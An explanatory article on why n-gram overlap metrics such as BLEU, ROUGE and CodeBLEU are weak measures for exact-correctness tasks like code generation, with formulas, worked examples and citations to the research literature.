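# Why BLEU and ROUGE are weak measures when an output must be exactly correct

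## What BLEU and ROUGE were built to measure, and what exact correctness requires

BLEU and ROUGE automatically score text that a machine has written. Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation and ROUGE in 2004 for summarization. Both give a higher score when the machine's text shares more short word sequences with a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. Counting these sequences is fast and inexpensive, and it requires no understanding of either text. Researchers later applied the same scores to tasks such as writing program code, where a text that is almost right may be useless.

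Suppose the correct sentence is "the train leaves at nine" and a system writes "the morning train leaves at ten". The candidate is the output being scored, here the system's sentence, and the reference is the correct sentence. A token is the unit that the metric counts. Here each word is a token, so the candidate has six and the reference has five. In program code a token is usually a name or a symbol, and "x+1" has three tokens. In an encoded string a token may be a single character. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. For example, "train leaves" is a 2-gram, or bigram, that occurs in both sentences.

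Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. For single words it is 4/6 here, because "morning" and "ten" are not in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. For single words it is 4/5, because only "nine" is missing. Any score computed from such counts is an overlap metric.

Exact match is a cruder measure. It is 1 if the candidate equals the reference and 0 otherwise, so the sentence about the train gets 0. Evaluators often normalize both strings first, for example by ignoring capitalization or extra spaces. They need to report these steps, because each one determines which differences don't count. The average score over a test set is exact-match accuracy. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (KC and Morrison, 2023) defines it as the fraction of test samples for which the model predicts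 the entire sequence correctly.

A traveller who trusts the candidate misses the train, yet an overlap metric that counts single words gives it partial credit, well above zero, because four of its six words are right. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) points out that whenever a candidate matches the reference exactly, every other reference-based metric also reaches its highest value. But a candidate can have a high overlap score and still have an exact match score of 0.

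### A stand-in for human judges

Partial credit suited the problem that BLEU was meant to solve. Developers of translation systems changed their programs daily and wanted to know which changes helped, but human evaluation could take weeks or months. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed an inexpensive stand-in for human judges, which they named the "bilingual evaluation understudy". They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

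BLEU had to allow for differences in wording because a sentence usually has many perfect translations. It therefore accepts several references and counts a matching n-gram wherever it appears in the sentence. In one of the paper's examples, three human translations of the same Chinese sentence begin "It is a guide to action", "It is the guiding principle" and "It is the practical guide". In a good candidate translation, 17 of the 18 words appear in at least one reference, compared with 8 of 14 in a poor one. The gap is wider for bigrams, with 10 of 17 matching in the good candidate and 1 of 13 in the poor one. Exact match is close to useless for translation. It would give both candidates 0, because even the good one differs from every reference.

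BLEU scores range from 0 to 1, but they don't measure the proportion of sentences that are correct. A human translator in the same paper scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four. A competent professional can score far below 1 by choosing different words from the references.

Papineni and colleagues tested whether BLEU tracked human opinion using translations from three commercial programs and two human translators, one a native speaker of English and the other a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. Two groups of ten judges rated 250 pairs of a Chinese sentence and its English translation (50 sentences, each with five translations) on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One group were native English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency. The other group were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for several years. Across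 the five sets of translations, BLEU correlated with the average ratings of the English speakers at 0.99 and with those of the bilingual group at 0.96.

These correlations are very high, but each is based on only five points, one per system. Two of the points are human translators, whose scores (0.19 and 0.26) are far above the machines' (0.05 to 0.09), and a gap that large is almost enough by itself to produce a high correlation. Perhaps more impressively, BLEU also ranked the two closest machines in the order that the judges preferred.

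BLEU was designed to compare systems, not individual sentences, and this matters most for exact tasks. Papineni and colleagues warn in a footnote that BLEU has to agree with human judgment only when averaged over a test corpus, and that scores on individual sentences "will often vary from human judgments". Their example is a system that writes "East Asian economy" where all the references happen to have "economy of East Asia". The phrase is fluent and correct, but BLEU penalizes it heavily on the longer n-grams. Papineni and colleagues expected such differences to cancel out when every system is scored against the same references. That is a reasonable argument for using BLEU to rank systems, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular output is correct.

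Later evidence supports this warning. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. They supported using BLEU for its original purpose, as a diagnostic tool for people developing translation systems, but not for evaluating individual texts or language systems outside translation. Even within translation, the correlations varied widely, from 0.12 to 0.90 across ten yearly evaluations of German-to-English news translation.

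ROUGE applies the same idea to summaries. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at one large summarization conference would take over 3,000 hours, and proposed counting how much of a human-written summary reappears in the machine's. ROUGE therefore emphasizes recall, while BLEU emphasizes precision. As with BLEU, Lin tested it by correlating each system's average score with human ratings.

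### One correct string, or many strings with one meaning

A translation with one clumsy phrase still informs its reader, and a summary that omits a detail still works as a summary. In many other tasks, a small error makes the output wrong, though these tasks differ in how many strings count as correct.

Some tasks allow exactly one correct output. A part number with a wrong digit identifies another part, or none. Base64, a common way of writing arbitrary binary data in printable characters, is another example. It turns every three bytes into four characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) lists "Zm9vYmFy" as the encoding of "foobar". If the final "y" is changed to "z", seven of the eight characters are still correct, but the string decodes to "foobas".

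Even here, uniqueness depends on rules. The letter "f" is encoded as "Zg==", where the second character has four spare bits that Josefsson requires encoders to set to zero. An encoder that didn't do this could produce "Zh==", which a lenient decoder would also turn into "f". Because the rules allow only one correct string, an evaluator can test correctness by exact match; otherwise it would have to decode both strings and compare the results.

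Other tasks have one required meaning and many correct strings. A Python function that adds 1 to every number in a list can use a loop or a one-line expression, with any variable names. A query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can usually list two conditions in either order. In SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, "CCO" and "OCC" both mean ethanol. A theorem stated formally for a proof-checking program can use x and y or a and b as variable names. Programs in different languages may look even less alike. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) describes semantically identical programs that differ in syntax, structure and idiom.

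Exact match against a single reference fails correct answers that differ from the reference. Evaluators have two main alternatives. They can judge a program's functional correctness, meaning whether it does what the task asked, usually by running tests. Or they can apply an equivalence check, which decides whether two different strings mean the same thing, for example by converting both to a standard form.

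This variety only superficially resembles the variety among good translations, so it doesn't justify using an overlap metric. Translation quality varies by degrees, but a small change to a formal string can change its meaning completely. "COC" contains the same three characters as "CCO" and "OCC", but it represents dimethyl ether, a gas. A function that subtracts 1 instead of adding it returns a wrong answer for every number in the list. Replacing "less than" with "at most" in a theorem produces a different statement, which may be false.

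In program repair, the input is a faulty program and the reference is the same program with the fault removed, often a change of only a few tokens. A system that returns the input unchanged has repaired nothing, but its output is very close to the reference. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (2023) prefers exact match because a naive copy can earn a higher BLEU score with no exact matches.

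### How the scores passed from translation to code

Programming researchers adopted these scores along with machine translation techniques. In *Phrase-based statistical translation of programming languages*, Karaivanov, Raychev and Vechev (2014) trained a translation system on 20,499 pairs of methods (short units of a program) in C# and Java. When they tested it on 1,000 new C# methods, the Java compiler accepted about 60 percent of the best system's translations. They also checked the meaning of 50 compiled methods drawn at random and found that 34 were equivalent to the reference. If that sample is representative, roughly two in five of all the translations were right.

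BLEU was adopted in a similar way for generating code from English descriptions. In *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation*, Ling and colleagues (2016) asked models to write the code that implements a card in a trading-card game, given the card's text, and included two ordinary translation systems among their baselines. They reported exact match because it indicates how many outputs a programmer could use without editing. They added BLEU because exact match gave no "degree of closeness" to the correct code. The best argument for partial credit in programming is that a nearly correct program may save someone work. But they also noted that correct code need not match the reference, and that running the code was hard to arrange for cards with random or conditional effects.

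In their own results, code that resembled the reference was rarely exactly right. On cards from the game Hearthstone, a baseline that copied the code of the most similar card in the training data scored 62.5 out of 100 on BLEU and got no card exactly right. Their system scored 65.6 and got three of 66 cards (4.5 percent) exactly right.

Later papers kept using both measures. *Abstract Syntax Networks for Code Generation and Semantic Parsing* (2017) reported them to allow direct comparison with Ling's results. Yin and Neubig (2017) also used both in *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation*, but noted that it was unclear whether BLEU was a suitable proxy for what code means. They examined 150 outputs that had failed exact match and found only about 2 percent of them equivalent to the reference. Exact match was therefore less harsh in practice than in principle, at least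 for those models and those two datasets, one of which consisted of single lines of code. A 2022 survey, *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code*, attributed the use of BLEU largely to many earlier researchers having framed code generation as translation from English.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued that comparing a program with a reference cannot account for the large space of programs that behave identically. They instead scored their models on 164 hand-written problems by running unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's results. Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. A 2025 survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, calls pass@k the de facto standard for code generation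 benchmarks.

Researchers still use overlap metrics. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses pass@k as its primary measure and reports a ROUGE score and CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU adapted to code, as complementary signals. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) calls the validity of BLEU for code generation "debatable" and forbids researchers to justify any metric solely because earlier studies used it.

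## How BLEU and ROUGE turn shared n-grams into a score

BLEU and ROUGE start by counting the n-grams that the candidate and reference share. They differ in what they divide that count by, how they treat n-grams of different lengths, and how they handle a candidate that is too long or too short. These choices made sense for prose, but on a line of code they can give a wrong program a higher score than a correct one.

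### BLEU step by step

Repeating a common word can inflate plain precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a system that outputs "the the the the the the the" for the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven words occur in a reference, so the precision for single words is 7/7. BLEU prevents this by clipping the counts, so that an n-gram is credited at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that contains it most often. The first reference contains "the" twice and the second contains it once, so only two of the seven words are credited and the modified precision is 2/7. For bigrams it is 0, because neither reference contains "the the".

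BLEU computes the modified precision over a whole test set. For n-grams of length n it is

pₙ = clipped n-gram matches in all candidates ÷ n-grams in all candidates

BLEU compares each candidate sentence only with its own reference, but it adds up the counts for all the sentences before dividing. Long outputs therefore weigh more than short ones. A candidate of 103 tokens contributes 100 4-grams to the total and a candidate of seven tokens contributes four, whereas exact-match accuracy counts each candidate once.

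This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄, for runs of one to four tokens. Papineni and colleagues intended single words to measure whether a translation has the right content, and longer runs to measure its fluency. They found that precision falls roughly exponentially as the runs get longer, so single words would dominate an ordinary average. BLEU instead uses the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four precisions. They stopped at four because that maximum agreed best with the ratings of their English-speaking judges, although three and five did about as well. Four tokens cover much less in code than in English, where four words often make a phrase. Every operator and bracket in code is a token, so the four tokens "count % 2 !=" are only part of a comparison.

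Precision penalizes a candidate for extra words but not for missing ones. If the candidate is "of the" and the references are full sentences containing that phrase, its precision is 2/2 for single words and 1/1 for bigrams. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, but Papineni and colleagues decided against it because BLEU allows several references, and a good translation uses only one of their wordings. Suppose the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls every word in all three, but "I always do" is plainly a better translation.

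Instead, BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. Let c be the total length of the candidates. Let r be the total length of the references, taking for each candidate the reference closest to it in length. Then

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

When the lengths are equal, BP is exp(0), which is 1. When the candidates have 90 percent of the reference length it is about 0.89, and at half the length it is about 0.37. BLEU calculates this penalty for the whole test set too, because a penalty on each sentence would punish small deviations in short sentences harshly. The complete formula is

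BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The second factor often appears in papers as exp(¼ × (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)), which has the same value. In many papers the score is also multiplied by 100, so 0.25 becomes 25 "points".

The argument against recall applies only when there are several references. With one reference, recall is well defined, but BLEU still uses the brevity penalty instead. The penalty depends only on length, so it is the same whether the missing tokens were essential or redundant, and that difference matters a good deal in code.

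### Scoring a single output

BLEU's geometric mean is zero if any of its n-gram precisions is zero. Papineni and colleagues noted that this is harsh but expected it to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, where some candidate will share a 4-gram with its reference. A zero score is common when BLEU is computed on a single sentence. In the train example from the previous section, the candidate is "the morning train leaves at ten" and the reference is "the train leaves at nine". The candidate matches on 4 of 6 words, 2 of 5 bigrams, 1 of 4 3-grams and 0 of 3 4-grams, so its BLEU score is 0, the same as for a candidate with no matching words. An output of fewer than four tokens has no 4-grams to match.

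Evaluators who want BLEU scores for single sentences therefore smooth the counts, which means replacing the zeros with small values. There is no agreed way to do this, and *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven methods. The simplest replaces a match count of 0 with a small constant, which is 0.1 in that paper. The official scoring program of NIST, the US standards agency, uses 1/2 for the first n-gram length without a match, 1/4 for the next and so on. A third method, from *ORANGE* (Lin and Och, 2004), adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every n above 1. The train sentence scores 0.22 with the first method, 0.32 with the second and 0.43 with the third, so a sentence-level BLEU score means little unless the paper says which method produced it.

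Smoothing brings the scores closer to human opinion, though not very close. Chen and Cherry took pairs of translations of the same sentence, one of which human judges had preferred, and measured how often BLEU scored the preferred one higher. They used Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs where the metric and the judges agree minus the number where they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For translation into English, tau was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. The highest value means agreement on only about 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. When they averaged the sentence scores to rank whole systems, the choice of smoothing method made almost no difference.

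### One name, many settings

Smoothing is only one of the settings that change a BLEU score. Post (2018) argued in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that BLEU is a family of methods and that papers often fail to say which one they used. Scoring one English-to-Finnish system against two references instead of one raised its score from 22.04 to 25.25. The larger practical problem was tokenization, the step that splits text into tokens. Scores for one German-to-English system differed by 1.8 points across common ways of preparing the same output and reference, a larger difference than the improvements many papers report. Post released SacreBLEU, a program that applies its own fixed tokenization and prints a line listing every setting.

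A fixed tokenizer makes scores comparable, but one designed for ordinary prose can be wrong for formal notation. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example using glosses, which are written labels for signs. In the gloss "GERN1*", the digit and the asterisk are part of the label. SacreBLEU's default tokenizer splits off the asterisks and counts each as a token. A candidate of seven labels therefore becomes 11 tokens, its asterisks match those in the reference, and it scores 25.61. Without the splitting, it scores 10.18, and even that score comes partly from smoothing, because the candidate shares no run of three labels with the reference.

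The original BLEU also ignores capitalization. This is harmless in most English sentences, but in Python "Count" and "count" are different names.

### ROUGE-N: recall, precision and F1

ROUGE-N, where N is the length of the n-grams, divides by the reference:

ROUGE-N recall = n-grams shared by candidate and reference ÷ n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. The scores are separate, so a zero for long n-grams doesn't remove the credit for short ones as it does in BLEU. When there are several references, Lin scores the candidate against each one and takes the best result, which avoids the problem that led Papineni and colleagues to reject recall. Some later software can also average the scores across references. That is a poor choice for exact tasks, because a candidate identical to one correct reference would score below 1 whenever another correct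 reference differed from it.

The precision form divides the same matches by the number of n-grams in the candidate. An F-measure combines precision P and recall R:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (R + β² × P)

The number β sets the weight of recall (R) relative to precision (P). With β = 1, they count equally, and the score is F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R). As β grows, F approaches recall.

Lin's own evaluation used recall alone. The data came from the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarization evaluations. For scores that use an F-measure, the conference set β so high that precision no longer affected the result. Recall was a reasonable choice there because the tasks specified an approximate summary length, from 10 to 400 words, so a system could not gain much by writing more. Code generation usually has no such limit. A model that wrote both the correct condition and its opposite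 would still get full recall for the correct one.

Later packages usually report F1, often with precision and recall beside it. The three numbers look like three pieces of evidence, but they contain less than that. If candidate and reference share m tokens and have lengths c and r, then

P = m/c, R = m/r, F1 = 2m/(c + r)

When c equals r, precision, recall and F1 are the same. In an example from the documentation of MMEval, a library of evaluation metrics, all three are 0.8333, or 5/6, for "the cat is on the mat" and "a cat is on the mat". A small difference in length changes the scores little. If 90 tokens match and the candidate has 105 tokens to the reference's 100, precision is 0.857, recall is 0.900 and F1 is 0.878. In tasks such as program repair or encoding, where a model's outputs are usually about as long as the references, a table with all three columns therefore gives nearly the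 same number three times. Any gap between precision and recall reflects only the difference in length, since R/P equals c/r.

### ROUGE-L and the order of words

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. Precision is the LCS length divided by the candidate's length, recall is the LCS length divided by the reference's length, and the F-measure combines them as before.

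Lin illustrates the advantage of ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". The first has a grammatical slip, and the second reverses who killed whom. Both contain three of the reference's four words and one of its three bigrams, "the gunman", so they tie at 3/4 on ROUGE-1 and 1/3 on ROUGE-2. ROUGE-L scores the first higher because its longest common subsequence with the reference is "police the gunman", which gives 3/4, while the second's is only "the gunman", which gives 2/4.

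Lin concluded that ROUGE-L can work reliably on single sentences, but the example shows only that it helps when the serious error is a change of word order. If the candidate is "police saved the gunman", the LCS is still "police the gunman" and the score is 0.75, the same as for the harmless slip. Overlap metrics score all unmatched tokens alike, whether they are nearly right or mean the opposite.

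ROUGE-L also misses some differences in word order, as Lin points out. For "the gunman police killed", the LCS is either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both, so this candidate gets the same 0.5 as "the gunman kill police", which reverses the meaning. Lin's package therefore includes two more variants, though both still count only shared tokens. ROUGE-W gives extra weight to consecutive matches. ROUGE-S counts pairs of words in the same order with any gap between them, and gives 0.5 to "police kill the gunman", 0.333 to "the gunman police killed" and 0.167 to "the gunman kill police".

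ROUGE-L has two versions for texts of several lines, and the difference matters for code. Google's *ROUGE score*, a Python package that reproduces the results of Lin's original program, calls them rougeL and rougeLsum. The first ignores line breaks and compares the texts as single sequences. The second treats each line as a sentence, compares every reference line with every candidate line, and combines the matches, so the order of the lines doesn't affect the score. A two-line program that prints a total before calculating it would have a rougeLsum score of 1.0 against a reference with the same lines in the correct order.

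### A wrong program that outscores a correct one

The following example needs only one line of Python. The reference is

if count % 2 != 0 :

The reference line, "if count % 2 != 0 :", has seven tokens, separated here by spaces. It tests whether count is odd, because "count % 2" is the remainder when count is divided by 2. One candidate has "==" in place of "!=", so it tests the opposite, whether count is even. The other candidate, "if count % 2 :", has five tokens and is correct because Python treats any number except zero as true.

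| | Wrong: if count % 2 == 0 : | Correct: if count % 2 : |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 6 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| Matching 2-grams | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Matching 3-grams | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Matching 4-grams | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.489 | 0.707 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.670 |
| BLEU | 0.489 | 0.474 |
| Longest common subsequence | 6 | 5 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 6/7 = 0.857 | 5/5 = 1 |
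| ROUGE-L recall | 6/7 = 0.857 | 5/7 = 0.714 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.857 | 0.833 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Test with count = 3 | fails | passes |

The only unmatched token in the wrong candidate is "==". The four matching bigrams are "if count", "count %", "% 2" and "0 :", the two matching 3-grams are "if count %" and "count % 2", and the one matching 4-gram is "if count % 2". The product of the four precisions is 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4, or 0.0571. The candidate is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score is the fourth root of that product, 0.489.

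Every token in the correct candidate matches. It shares the same n-grams with the reference except for "0 :", and its only unmatched n-grams are the three that contain "2 :". The product of the n-gram precisions is 1 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.707. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 7/5), or 0.670, which lowers the score to 0.474.

The wrong program therefore scores higher on both metrics. The correct program has higher precision at every n-gram length and scores lower on BLEU only because it is shorter. The two tokens it omits, "!= 0", are redundant in Python, but the brevity penalty applies anyway. The omission also lowers its ROUGE-L score by reducing recall. Using recall alone, as Lin's evaluation did, would widen the gap, giving the wrong program 0.857 and the correct one 0.714.

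The wrong program's lead on BLEU is small, but several reasonable changes to the settings widen it. With Lin and Och's smoothing, the wrong program scores 0.59 and the correct one 0.53. With a tokenizer that splits off every punctuation mark, "!=" and "==" each become two tokens and now share a "=", and the scores become 0.50 and 0.39. The wrong program also scores higher when the output is longer. If the line is in the middle of an otherwise identical program of 100 tokens, and none of the changed n-grams occurs elsewhere, the wrong version scores 0.974 and the correct one 0.964.

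Some ROUGE software does even worse with its default settings. According to the documentation for *rouge score* in TorchMetrics, another metrics library, the function replaces every character that is not a letter or a digit with a space before splitting the text into words. Both the reference and the wrong program then become "if count 2 0", so the wrong program gets a perfect 1.0 on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The correct program becomes "if count 2" and gets 0.857 on ROUGE-L F1.

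Google's package has another setting made for prose, optional stemming, which removes word endings such as "-ing". It would reduce "sorted" to "sort", but in Python the function "sorted" returns a new list, while the method "sort" rearranges an existing one.

Exact match also can't separate the two programs, because it rejects both, including the correct one. A single test can separate them. When count is 3, the remainder is 1, so the reference and the correct candidate both run the code that follows the line, and the wrong candidate skips it. Any other whole number would work too, because the wrong condition is true exactly when the right one is false.

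### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair BLEU for programs without having to run them. Their complaint was that BLEU gives the reserved words of a programming language no more weight than any other token, ignores the nested structure of code, and takes no account of what the code computes. CodeBLEU keeps BLEU and adds three parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

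The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the F-measure.)

BLEU_weight is a single-token precision multiplied by the brevity penalty. Reserved words such as "if" and "return" count five times as much as other tokens in this precision.

Match_ast compares syntax. A parser turns each program into an abstract syntax tree, which shows how its expressions and statements nest. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. The comparison ignores the trees' leaves, which hold variable and function names, so different names do not lower the score.

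Match_df compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. It represents these dependencies as a graph, renames the variables in order of appearance, and computes the share of the reference's dependencies that also occur in the candidate. Match_df and Match_ast both divide by counts from the reference, so they measure recall.

An example from Ren and colleagues shows why they included a data-flow component in CodeBLEU. A function returns x when it should return y. Its BLEU score is still 95.47 out of 100, and its syntax match is 100 because the two syntax trees differ only in a name. The data flow differs because the returned value comes from another variable. But CodeBLEU is a weighted sum, so an error that lowers only one component's score can lower the total by no more than that component's weight.

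The same paper gives two further examples. In the first, the candidate has the wrong return type, an undeclared variable and a missing closing brace. Its four parts are 75.43 (BLEU), 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67, and with equal weights its CodeBLEU is 69.73. This is lower than its BLEU but still high for a program that would not compile. In the second, the candidate differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable, so it is correct. Its BLEU is 75.71 and its CodeBLEU is 88.04. Both metrics rank the correct candidate higher, CodeBLEU by a wider margin, but neither score shows whether the program works.

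The scores also depend on the weights. Ren and colleagues calculated these examples with 0.25 for each part but recommended 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Of the settings they tried, this was the best general one for agreement with programmers' ratings. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) presents the recommended weights as part of the formula. With those weights, the program that doesn't compile would score about 66 and the correct one about 95. As with BLEU, a paper needs to state its settings.

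CodeBLEU can still score the wrong program above the correct one in the "count % 2" example. Replacing "!=" with "==" leaves the data flow unchanged, and if the parser treats the operator as a leaf, the syntax match is unchanged too. The wrong program then gets full scores on both and 10/11 on the weighted tokens, since "if" counts five times and five of the other six tokens match. With the recommended weights, its CodeBLEU is 0.94. The correct program can't get more than 0.91, even with full scores for syntax and data flow, because the brevity penalty lowers both of its n-gram scores.

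## What a single error does to the score

In the seven-token line above, one wrong operator cut BLEU to 0.489. The same error lowers BLEU far less in a longer output, and a short calculation gives the exact drop.

### One wrong token

Suppose the reference has L tokens, all different, and the candidate is identical except for one wrong token with at least three tokens on either side. The wrong token can be the first, second, third or fourth member of a 4-gram, so four of the candidate's L − 3 overlapping 4-grams fail to match. For the same reason, three of the L − 2 trigrams, two of the L − 1 bigrams and one of the L single tokens fail.

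With L = 20 the four precisions are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17. Their product is 0.542, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.858. There is no brevity penalty because the lengths are equal. For any length the product simplifies, and the score is

BLEU = ((L − 5)(L − 7) ÷ (L(L − 2)))^(1/4)

If one token in the middle of an otherwise correct output of L tokens is replaced with a wrong one, BLEU is close to 1 − 2.5/L for long outputs. The 2.5 is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are the numbers of 1-grams, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams that contain the wrong token. ROUGE-L is exactly 1 − 1/L, because the longest common subsequence loses one token.

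An error in the last token lowers BLEU less, because only one n-gram of each length contains that token. With L = 20, the precisions are 19/20, 18/19, 17/18 and 16/17. Their product simplifies to 16/20, and BLEU is the fourth root of that, 0.946.

| Tokens (L) | BLEU, error in the middle | BLEU, error in the last token | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
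| 50 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Real code repeats tokens, so some of the altered n-grams may occur elsewhere in the reference. That can only raise BLEU above these figures.

The penalty for a single error depends only on the length of the output and the position of the error. If a 20-token function ends with the name of the variable it returns, and the candidate has the wrong name there, the function is useless but its BLEU score falls by only about 0.05. A misspelled word in the middle of an error message changes no result but lowers BLEU by 0.14. Renaming a variable that occurs twice is also harmless, but if the two occurrences are well separated in the middle of the 20 tokens, it lowers BLEU to 0.71 and ROUGE-L to 0.90. The correct program then scores well below one with a single fatal error.

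In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) used a tool to make small changes to Python programs, such as deleting an arithmetic operator. They ran each altered program and its original on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs. Across 2,652 altered programs, the average similarity to the original was 0.92 on a scale that combines text and syntax, but the outputs agreed on only about 9 percent of the inputs.

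On short lines, though, BLEU is less lenient than its critics sometimes suggest. In *BLEU it All Away!*, Applis (2022) describes the BLEU score between "return (a + b) == (b - a);" and "return (a - b) == (b + a);" as near perfect. The two lines do differ in meaning, since the first expression is true when a is zero and the second when b is zero. But if each symbol is a token, the precisions for sequences of one to four tokens are 13/13, 8/12, 5/11 and 2/10, which gives a BLEU score of 0.50. The score is perfect only in the variant that counts single tokens, which Applis also mentions and some papers use.

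### The same tokens in a different order

If an output keeps all 20 tokens of the reference but swaps the first ten with the last ten, every token still matches. The only n-grams that fail to match are the one bigram, two 3-grams and three 4-grams that cross the new join. The 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 20/20, 18/19, 16/18 and 14/17, and BLEU is 0.91. ROUGE-L falls to 0.5 because the longest common subsequence can contain only one of the two halves.

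Swapping two neighboring tokens in the middle, such as two digits, makes the metrics disagree in the opposite direction. Three bigrams, four 3-grams and five 4-grams no longer match, so BLEU is 0.82, while ROUGE-L is 0.95. ROUGE-L is higher because it measures how much of the sequence is still in order, while BLEU in effect counts the places where it is broken.

Swapping the two halves gives 0.91 and 0.5 whether or not their order matters. The swap doesn't affect the program's result if the halves are independent assignments, but the program fails if the second half uses a value that the first half calculates.

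Moving a single token can be just as serious. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019) describes a translated method with a misplaced opening brace. Human raters gave the method a low score for meaning, but its BLEU score was high. By the same arithmetic as before, moving one token a long way inside a method of 100 different tokens leaves BLEU at 0.96 and ROUGE-L at 0.99. The same study gives an example of the reverse, a translation with the highest possible rating for meaning but a BLEU score of only 0.4.

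Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, calculated how many reorderings of one translation BLEU can't tell apart. They began by marking every place in the candidate where two neighboring words don't form a matching bigram. These places divide the candidate into blocks, and no matching n-gram crosses from one block to the next. The blocks can therefore go in any order without losing a match. A candidate of k tokens with b matching bigrams has k − b blocks, so at least

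(k − b)! = (k − b) × (k − b − 1) × … × 1

arrangements score as well as the original. (A few may score higher, if a new join happens to create a match.)

Callison-Burch and colleagues give the example of a machine-translated news sentence about officials taking a prisoner to a plane. It has 18 tokens and 10 matching bigrams, so its parts can be arranged in 8!, or 40,320, ways without lowering the score. One arrangement begins "which will he was , when taken Appeared calm". For some longer sentences in the same evaluation, the number was above 10^73. They also point out that "black" and "helicopters" could replace the unmatched words "when" and "taken" without lowering the score.

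They call this a theoretical point, since no translation system shuffles its output at random. They also acknowledge that it applies less to candidates that are nearly right. A candidate with one wrong token in the middle has three blocks and only six (3!) arrangements, and an exact match has one. Substitution is still a problem for exact tasks, because many different wrong tokens can produce the same score. Suppose the reference is a string of 20 different characters from an alphabet of 64, and the candidate has one wrong character. There are 14 positions with at least three characters on each side, and 63 wrong characters for each, so 882 different wrong strings have a BLEU score of 0.858.

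### The floor created by common syntax

So far the candidate has been almost identical to the reference. Programs that have nothing to do with each other also share many n-grams, because every program in a language uses the same brackets, reserved words and idioms. Consider these two Java methods, the first as the reference:

public static int sum(int a, int b) { return a + b; }

public static int max(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }

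The first method adds two numbers and the second returns the larger one. If each symbol counts as a token, the candidate matches the reference on 16 of 22 tokens, 13 of 21 bigrams, 10 of 20 3-grams and 7 of 19 4-grams, which gives a BLEU score of 0.54. All seven matching 4-grams come from one stretch, "(int a, int b) { return a", which could appear near the start of thousands of unrelated methods.

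According to Applis, Eghbali and Pradel (2022) found in *CrystalBLEU* that two random samples of English literature have a BLEU score of about 20 out of 100, and two random samples of Java about 40. They attribute the higher score for Java to the "syntactic verbosity and coding conventions" of programming languages. If 40 is the score for unrelated code, a score of 60 is only a third of the way from there to a perfect score.

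Code comments have a similar problem. In *Code to Comment "Translation"*, Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020) found that datasets for generating these comments are far more repetitive than ordinary English translations. They warn that a system could raise its score, perhaps misleadingly, by learning a few frequent phrases such as "factory method for" and "delegates to the".

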